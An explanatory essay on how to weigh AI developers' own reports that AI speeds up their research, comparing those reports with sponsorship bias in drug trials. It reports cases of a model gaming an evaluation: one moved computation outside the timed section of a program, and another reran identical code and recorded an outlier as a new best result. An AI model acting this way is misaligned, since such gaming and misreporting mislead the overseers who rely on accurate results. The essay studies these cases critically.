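# How much weight to give AI developers' own reports that AI is speeding up their research

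## What does it mean to say that AI is speeding up AI research?

AI research automation is the share of the work in building AI systems that is done by AI instead of people. This share was small until recently. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote a few per cent of the company's code before February 2025 and most of it by May 2026. Developers say that this help is speeding up their research, and some forecasters expect faster research to produce better AI, which would speed up research further. Most of the evidence comes from self-reports, which are statements by a developer about its own research based on data only the developer holds. Whether to believe such a statement depends on exactly what it claims, because "speeding up" can refer to several quantities that differ by large factors.

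### The work of building a model

A large language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the program does its tasks well. Before the big run, researchers test changes, such as a different mix of data or a new way of rewarding good answers, on smaller models and keep the changes that work. Afterward, they evaluate the result on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

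*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, groups the same tasks by job. Research scientists choose hypotheses, try to explain unexpected results and decide which experiments get computing power. Research engineers write the code, look for bugs and monitor long runs for crashes.

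AI does the most in the engineers' half of the work. Coding agents, models that write, run and correct code on their own, now do much of the programming. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers. One company employee at the workshop described using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. According to Anthropic, by mid-2026 Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an already specified experiment, but it was still well behind them at choosing goals. People still made most of the decisions about which problem to work on, which result to trust and when to give up.

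### Five quantities that go by one name

A hypothetical team of ten researchers has a fixed number of chips for experiments. Before AI, each researcher spent half the week writing code and the other half on everything else, including picking experiments, reading results, and arguing about what to do next. Now coding agents write nine in ten lines of code, and each researcher merges four times as much code as before. AI doesn't help with their other work.

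| Quantity | What it measures | The invented team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Lines that AI wrote, out of all the lines merged into the codebase | 90% |
| Code output | Code merged per contributor in a given time, here compared with the time before AI | 4 times |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which AI raises what one researcher achieves, as if that person worked that many times faster | 2 times |
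| Research speed-up | The factor by which AI raises the developer's overall pace of AI progress, compared with the same developer without AI help | About 1.3 times |
| Acceleration | The rise in the rate at which models improve compared with an earlier period, whatever the cause | About 1.8 times, if training runs also start growing faster |

The share of code that AI writes is a very weak indicator of how much code gets written. If agents wrote the same code people would have written, and people spent the saved hours checking it, the share would still be 90% but output would not change. Toner and colleagues note that some observers liken AI tools to modern programming languages, which spare people from writing machine code by hand. Compilers, the programs that translate those languages into machine code, have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody treats that share as a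 measure of how fast research goes.

Converting an increase in code output into researcher uplift requires an economic model. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a standard one called the Cobb-Douglas function. If *M* is the factor by which code output rises and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI, uplift is *M* to the power *β*. For the invented team, that is 4^0.5, or 2. Most of the extra code is worth less than the old code because the team has no extra ideas to test or extra hours to read the results. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with these modelling assumptions. A different model could assume that every idea needs a fixed amount of code. Uplift would then be lower, and even instant code could at most double the pace of someone who used to spend half the week coding.

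"Uplift" also has several meanings. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about one of Anthropic's models, separates them. The one that matches researcher uplift is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, for it to do equally well with no AI. Another is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This tends to be a larger number, because last week's work includes jobs that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Neither is the same as the equivalent increase in staff, because doubling the staff is worth a good deal less than having the same staff work twice as fast.

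Research speed-up is even lower than uplift because researchers who work twice as fast still have the same chips to run their experiments on. Redwood Research models the pace of research as labour speed to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With uplift of 2 and no extra chips, research on better methods would go 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. But in the same essay, Redwood estimates that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better methods. The remaining third comes from bigger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Overall AI progress would therefore be 1.31 times as fast (two-thirds of 1.46 plus one-third).

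Those exponents are guesses. The essay treats 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, as somewhat plausible, which would put the invented team between about 1.15 and 1.4. The data do little to narrow that range. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used figures for four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power. On their scale, zero means that labour cannot replace computing power at all, and anything above one means that it can do so easily. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted experiments close in size to the newest models. Redwood's formula in effect assumes a value of exactly one. If the lower estimate is right, the invented team's research on methods hardly speeds up at all, however much code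 it writes.

Human judgement also limits the team, because AI did not speed up the half of the week that depends on it. Computer scientists call the general principle Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. The bottleneck can also move. Anthropic expects it to become human review if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

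Acceleration is a comparison with the past, so it includes the effects of everything that changed. Suppose the invented team's company also starts enlarging its training runs faster than it used to, by enough to raise the pace 1.4 times on its own. Its models then improve about 1.8 times as fast as before, and AI help accounts for only part of that. Conversely, if good ideas are getting harder to find, a speed-up of 1.3 might only maintain the old pace, and an outsider looking at the steady trend would wrongly conclude that AI was contributing nothing. METR's staff treated the acceleration and AI's share of it separately when they examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026), they estimated that the pace of improvement on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and tentatively credited AI with about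 80% of the acceleration.

### Why it matters which quantity is meant

Forecasts of AI progress depend on a feedback loop in which better models help find better training methods, which produce better models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise in the score would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising lately. They base that 9% on the productivity gains that AI engineers report. So even a cautious academic estimate, which finds no self-sustaining acceleration so far, relies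 on self-reports, and errors in those reports affect the forecast.

Forecasts also depend heavily on whether reported speedups are real. According to Redwood Research, learning that a fourfold uplift at Anthropic was real would shorten the essay's median forecast for an "automated coder" from four years to about 1.3 years.

Safety policies depend on the same numbers. Several developers have promised to act at certain thresholds of capability or acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one of Anthropic's thresholds requires both a doubled pace of progress and AI as its plausible cause. A figure for code output cannot show whether a company has met that test, and a figure for researcher uplift can do so only with further assumptions. Kwa calculates that overall research would double in speed only at an uplift of about 3.5, while Redwood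 Research, which also allows for progress from bigger training runs, puts the point at about 5.3.

Toner and colleagues report that the workshop's participants disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off, but broadly agreed that a very rapid acceleration is possible and that preparation should begin now. Such an acceleration could happen inside companies with few visible effects until late, leaving governments and the public little time to respond.

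### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Companies often use their newest models for research before releasing them, and they may never release some of them. Whether progress appears to be speeding up can depend on whether those models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the released models on METR's chart of Anthropic's models could, on their own, be read as showing one jump in progress with no other change in its rate. He thinks adding the unreleased models rules out that reading. An outsider with a complete and accurate set of public scores could therefore still get the trend wrong.

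The most directly relevant measurements are also private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence behind one of Anthropic's public risk reports: the company's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff use its models. The public report only summarized this evidence. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they mostly test software engineering and leave out choosing research ideas.

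Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much of their research budgets developers spend on running AI models to do research. Existing figures on how developers divide their computing power can be hard to reconcile. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu, relying on a press report about the same company and year, assumed that research used one-third as much computing power as training. The first estimate counts as an experiment any training that did not feed directly into a public product, which probably explains some of the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much.

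Developers have a commercial reason to withhold details of how fast their research is going, because those details would also show competitors which methods work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The assessors could still publish their main conclusions, but readers can't see most of the evidence behind them. Access to internal evidence seems to affect the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the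 company's early-warning threshold.

### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has long faced a similar problem. To find out whether a drug works, researchers run a randomised trial, in which they assign patients by chance to either the drug or a comparison, such as a dummy pill or an older treatment. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so if one does clearly better, the drug is the likely cause. Before the trial, its planners choose a primary outcome, the main measure by which it should be judged, such as deaths within a year. The trial's sponsor pays for it and may gain from the result. The sponsor is often the drug's manufacturer, which may also design the trial and hold the data. An AI developer reporting on its own research is in a similar position to a sponsor, but its evidence is weaker because it has no comparison group. Research speed-up is defined relative to how fast the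 same company would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe.

Doctors and journal editors stopped taking drug-trial sponsors' results on trust because a sponsor can mislead them without inventing any data. A trial may record dozens of measures, and a few will favour the drug by luck. A sponsor who sees the results first can present one of those as the main result, which is called outcome switching, or publish only the trials that went well, which is called selective reporting. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had published one trial of its antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents while withholding others with less favourable results. The company settled that August without admitting wrongdoing. In September the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would consider new trials for publication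 only if the organisers had publicly registered them before enrolling the first patient.

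## What have AI developers reported about AI's part in their research?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published detailed accounts of how much of their research AI now does. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* came out on 4 June and drew on previously unreleased internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 6 September. Anthropic has also addressed the subject in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each major model to describe the model's abilities and risks. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained why it did not think AI had doubled the company's pace of progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats that conclusion for newer models.

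These documents have different purposes. The essay and the OpenAI post argue publicly that AI is changing research. In the system cards, Anthropic was explaining why AI had not yet sped up research enough to cross certain thresholds, because its safety policy requires it to say whether a model has crossed them.

| Source | Claim | Comparison | What the company left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, essay, June 2026 | Claude wrote over 80% of lines merged into production code in May 2026 | Low single digits before February 2025 | How much of that code people later rewrote |
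| Same essay | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 | 2024 in the main text, 2021–2025 in the introduction | Any adjustment for the value of the code |
| Same essay | Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast | About 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; 4 times for a skilled person in four to eight hours | What a person achieves with more time |
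| Same essay | Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026 | 26% six months earlier | How often people agree with the Claude model that judged success |
| Same essay | Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 | The rate across all of a researcher's decisions |
| Anthropic, system card, April 2026 | AI multiplied the overall pace of progress by less than 2 | The same company without AI | The formula, and the human research that it credited |
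| Anthropic, system card, September 2026 | AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace | The company's earlier pace | Many of the internal indicators |
| OpenAI, research post, September 2026 | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August | Less than 1 before June 2026 | Any estimate of the overall speed-up |
| Same post | OpenAI had built an automated "research intern" | A goal announced in autumn 2025 | The test and the pass mark |

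### Counting code

Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% in the essay covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic thinks the 80% is somewhat low, because its tracking system misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining 20% is code that other software generated automatically.

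OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar percentage in April 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But his figure included code that models had either written or co-written. A file in which a model filled in a few lines might count as co-written, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

The eightfold rise in code output has an inconsistent baseline. The essay's introduction compares mid-2026 with 2021–2025, while the main text compares it with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and lowers the multiple. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, eight times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the five-year average. *RSI Is the New AGI* gives a third baseline, the first quarter of 2023. The choice of baseline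 doesn't change the picture much, but anyone checking the number later will need to know which one was used.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The essay reports that many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about equal now, though staff don't all agree. Human review of the extra code has already become a bottleneck.

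Some of the most impressive examples involve work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's customer-facing software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would presumably never have paid someone for four years of this work, so it gained a useful clean-up rather than four years of labour. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch post for Anthropic's newest models, raises the same difficulty when it reports that they helped engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations".

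### Testing research skills

The 52-fold figure comes from a fixed exercise in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and repeatedly rewrites and times it, trying to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The Mythos Preview system card gives the average speed-up as 16.5-fold for Claude Opus 4.5, 34-fold for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.9-fold for Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that the size of the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it does not mean real training runs go 52 times as fast. The results are more informative for comparing models with each other than for comparing them with people, because Anthropic gives only what a skilled person reaches in four to eight hours, and a person with a month might get a lot further.

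Scores like these also need checking for cheating. Anthropic found that in some attempts at this exercise, Mythos Preview had moved the real computation outside the timed part of the program. The company excluded the runs its checks flagged and had people examine the highest-scoring ones by hand, which is a good reason to trust the published average more than a raw score.

In June Anthropic wrote that it runs this exercise every time it releases a model, but by September it had stopped. It did not run its automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, explaining that recent models had passed the highest human marks on many of them and that the results no longer counted for much in its threshold decisions. The explanation is reasonable and Anthropic gave it openly, but readers lost a series of results that had let them compare successive models on the same task.

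The 76% success rate comes from actual work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and covers problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model read each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done the job without correction. The rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months. Better models are the obvious explanation, but engineers may also have learned which open-ended problems Claude handles well, and people who trust an agent more may check its work less and so correct it less often. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

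The 64% figure is the most likely to mislead. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were using Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

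So the researcher had made a poor choice in every one of these cases, which favored the models. Anthropic says in the main text that this is not a like-for-like comparison, and that it meant the exercise to track models over time. In a footnote, it reports that at 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rate across all of a researcher's decisions presumably lies between 20% and 64%, depending on how often researchers go wrong, and Anthropic doesn't estimate it. The trend is also less certain than it looks, because the rise from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was 13 percentage points, and with 129 cases, chance alone can move a result by about eight points either way.

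The closest Anthropic has come to testing AI on a whole research project was an experiment from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% of the gap. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, around ten times what two people would work in a normal week, though agents can work in parallel. Their computing cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

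### Why Anthropic said AI had not doubled its pace

None of those figures measures research speed-up. Anthropic had to address speed-up directly in the Mythos Preview system card, because AI that doubled the pace of research would cross the threshold in its safety policy. AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross it.

A reason to suspect a doubling came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built mostly from internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its models' earlier scores and another to the recent ones, and the recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep. The range is wide because the recent line is fitted to very few models, so moving the breakpoint between the lines by one model changes the slope a lot.

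Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI was not the cause. Its main evidence was interviews with the people behind the advances, who said that the models available at the time had given them no significant help. The company called this its most direct evidence and also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers some more detail, but other readers don't know what the advances were, how many people Anthropic interviewed or what it asked them. The researchers also had to divide the credit for the advances between themselves and the models, which is hard to do fairly even with good intentions.

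Anthropic also pointed out that any AI help reflected in the bend in the trend must have come from earlier models, since Mythos Preview could not have helped develop itself before it existed. That is correct, but it leaves open whether Mythos Preview was about to speed up work on its successors.

Anthropic's technical staff reported an uplift of about 4 from Mythos Preview, though such estimates have problems of their own. The company also calculated that this would multiply overall progress by less than 2, and that doubling the pace would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40. It did not publish the calculation. If progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, those numbers imply a power of about 0.19, and an uplift of 4 would multiply progress by only 1.3. In Kwa's model, progress doubles at an uplift of about 3.5, which is less than staff reported. On Redwood Research's assumptions,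 an uplift of 4 multiplies progress by about 1.76. The same survey answer can therefore put Anthropic far below, just below or above the doubling threshold, depending on the formula used.

Anthropic's checks of its own staff's claims about Mythos Preview are the most useful evidence here for judging self-reports in general. In the first weeks of internal use, some people at the company claimed that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could not have found cases in which people had overlooked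 AI's help. Even so, enthusiastic insiders with full access to the facts had overestimated what the model did, and they corrected themselves only after checking.

Two months later, in its June essay, Anthropic again cited a fourfold estimate from staff, this time to support the view that many of them were doing their core work several times faster than they could without AI. This is consistent with the system card's statement, since one concerns uplift and the other research speed-up. But someone who read only the essay would get a much stronger impression of AI's effect than someone who read only the system card.

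Anthropic based the threshold decision mainly on judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who makes these decisions, concluded from talking to employees and watching research in progress that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. Anthropic conceded that it was difficult to show outsiders the basis for this conclusion and said it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. Its February 2026 assessment had also relied on staff opinion, and METR found that the primary basis was a survey of 16 employees.

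By September, Anthropic had more models to compare, and they scored above the old trend by about the same margin as Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore described that model's jump as a "one-time event" that had raised the trend line without making it steeper. The evidence for this is fairly imprecise, because the three newest models on the chart scored between 159.5 and 162, and the error range for the highest was 158 to 169.

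The September card also states that AI use had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. AI was therefore speeding up research somewhat, even though Anthropic saw no clear sign of dramatic acceleration. The size of the speed-up is unclear because Anthropic had removed many of its leading indicators from the public version of its August risk report. It also noted that the indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change.

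### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 (Bellan, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, 2025). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal.

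OpenAI had set a public deadline almost a year ahead, which is more than most corporate claims about AI offer. But "intern-level" is loose enough to fit many different tests, and the September post doesn't identify the test OpenAI used or the passing score. The post's most relevant data are success rates on tasks that researchers gave to agents. These rates generally rose between January and July 2026, according to an AI classifier that OpenAI applied to tasks with a known outcome. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. This fits OpenAI's definition, since interns also need supervision, but that definition describes something well short of an independent researcher.

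The post's best-known number is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time that agents spent running across its research organisation, divided it into eight-hour days, and compared the total with human labour. The result is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. The number measures running time, so an agent that took twice as long over the same task would count twice as much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. OpenAI has since repeated the figure in a post about what businesses can do with its models, where it also serves as advertising.

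By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the tenth who used it most were each using more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure. These figures show that agents have very quickly become part of ordinary work at OpenAI, but they don't show how much research the spending produces.

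OpenAI also reports that researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its supply of chips had also grown a lot, which would raise the number without any help from AI. More experiments may not mean more knowledge either, since a simple count includes unproductive ones. In one example from Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments at the end of an optimisation task. Most of them repeated identical code in search of a lucky measurement, and the model then recorded an outlier as a new best result.

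The post's more mundane evidence may be more persuasive. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and the company knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over those requests. Attendance also fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Nobody set up those channels to measure AI, so people had little reason to inflate the result. The declines suggest that agents are removing some everyday delays, but they don't show how much faster research goes as a result.

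OpenAI wrote that agents seemed to be "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but that the overall pace probably would not rise as fast as its individual metrics. It did not estimate an overall speed-up. Its breakdown of agent use shows that agents were doing more of every kind of research task in August than in January, but that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. This agrees with Anthropic's account of the work that remains for people.

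### What outsiders don't hear

Readers cannot tell how many other measures either company tracks, or whether those measures agree with the published ones, so they cannot rule out selective reporting. Even independent test results sometimes reach the public through the developer. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text for the system card. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

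Developers' reports can also lag behind the changes they describe. Code output at Anthropic began rising in 2025, but the company first published the internal data in June 2026. At OpenAI, agents' total running time was below human labour until June 2026 and grew to three times human labour by mid-August, but outsiders didn't learn of this until September. In May, it would have been wrong to infer from the lack of published figures that little was happening at either company.

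How much a developer publishes about AI's part in its research depends more on its policies and its competitors than on how much of that research it has automated. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to discuss the subject whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. A company without such a policy could automate just as much and publish nothing. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In its September post, OpenAI went on to call for a rule requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. If Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese developer releases fewer figures than Anthropic, that is no evidence that AI does less of its research.

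## How far do drug companies' trial results differ from independent ones?

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have measured sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour their funder's product. Drug trials suit this work because most published reports name the funder, and companies, universities and governments have often tested the same drugs. There are few independent studies to compare with AI developers' accounts of their own research, so medicine has much better evidence on how far a sponsor's interest can change a reported result.

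The broadest measurement is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that collects and weighs evidence on medical treatments. It covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Those papers included more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

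Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether the product worked. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 1.17 to 1.37. If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 company-funded ones would. The ratio was slightly higher, at 1.34, for favourable written conclusions. Only four papers had data on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to show whether company-funded studies reported favourable results more or less often.

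The company-funded studies looked at least as well run as the others. Reviewers usually judge a trial by how it assigned patients to treatments, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how many patients it lost track of, and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment (blinding). The two groups scored about the same on most of these, and company-funded studies did better on blinding. *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research* found something similar in heart trials published in 2017, where 85% of industry-funded trials properly concealed upcoming assignments, against 64% of the rest. A careful reader of the methods would therefore usually find nothing wrong, and Lundh's team concluded that the standard checks could not explain the bias.

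Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is stronger than the review's own ratings, which were moderate for the quality of the evidence on results and low for the evidence on conclusions. The review covers only papers published up to 2015, but more recent data are consistent with its findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of trials that combined industry money with other funding. Both percentages are probably higher than in ordinary trials, since researchers tend to cite successful trials more often.

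Some studies find no link between funding and outcome. In surgery, five of 11 studies found a link and six did not, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no statistically significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. However, 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials in that review had positive conclusions (80%), compared with seven of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio of these rates is 1.26, almost exactly Cochrane's average for results. With only 11 independent trials, a bias of that size would be very hard to tell from chance.

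A bigger problem is that a company could get more favourable results honestly. If it pays only for trials of drugs it expects to succeed, its trials should succeed more often. Joel Lexchin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2003, as *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* recounts. Bero made a related point in *Uncovering Hidden Bias in Clinical Research*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology. She said that comparing a whole body of studies can show that a bias exists without showing how it arose. Ruling out the innocent explanation requires comparing company and independent results for the same trials or the same drugs.

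### The same trials in two places

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States submit their trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the results itself. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published about the same trials.

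| The FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

Journals published 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. In the FDA's files, 51% of trials were positive. The published trials made the drugs' average effect look 32% larger than the full set did, and the exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

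Missing trials caused only part of the difference. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks the results down by drug. Every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) was published in a journal, but its estimated effect was 10% smaller when researchers used the FDA's figures. For sertraline and bupropion, at least 60% of the trials had no published results.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Psychiatric News noted that each of the 12 drugs beat a placebo even when the unpublished trials were included, so the published record had exaggerated a real effect.

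*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs by the follow-up's count. The rest were missing or looked positive in print. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the journals still exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by about 21%. (Standard deviations let researchers combine results from different rating scales.) The percentage exaggeration had fallen, but by less than the rise in honest reporting might suggest.

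### The same drugs with different sponsors

The economist Tamar Oostrom used another method to separate the sponsor's influence from the quality of the drug. When the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, it paid for trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Every trial compared the same two drugs, so Wyeth's choice of which drug to test cannot explain the difference.

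Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, applied this reasoning to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, measuring how much better a drug does against the same alternative when its own manufacturer is involved. For example, in trials of paroxetine, the drug in the New York lawsuit, that involved its manufacturer, 47% of patients on the drug improved substantially, against 31% on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points.

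Across all the pairs, a manufacturer's involvement raised its drug's reported advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage in the data (0.35). The manufacturer's drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out as the best in its trial.

The estimate drops to 0.10 if trials with more patients get more weight, and to about 0.15 if the analysis leaves out trials from before a drug's approval. For antipsychotics alone, it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate was 0.25 for pairs where every trial had industry funding and 0.16 for pairs where at least one trial had none. That difference makes sense, because each company wants its own drug to win, whereas a university or government agency has no financial reason to prefer either drug.

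Oostrom estimated that measured differences in trial design accounted for only 4% of the effect. The comparison covered trial length, dose, number of patients, and patients' age, sex and severity of illness, but not every choice that trial planners make. The estimate is also very uncertain, with an interval reaching up to 45%.

Non-publication mattered much more, but nobody knows how many trials are missing. Oostrom had results from 77 unpublished trials, and adding them to the analysis reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more must exist, because the data contained results for only 23% of the relevant antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, and there are three missing for each of those, the effect falls by about 50%. If there are three missing for every trial in the data, published or not, it falls by about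 90%. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. That is plausible, but the exact share depends as much on the assumptions as on the data.

The effect also fell from an average of 0.22 before leading journals began to require advance registration in 2005 to about 0.07 afterwards. Among registered trials, it was roughly zero. But only 12% of the trial data came from registered trials, and other disclosure rules and practices changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

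### How a sponsor can mislead without false data

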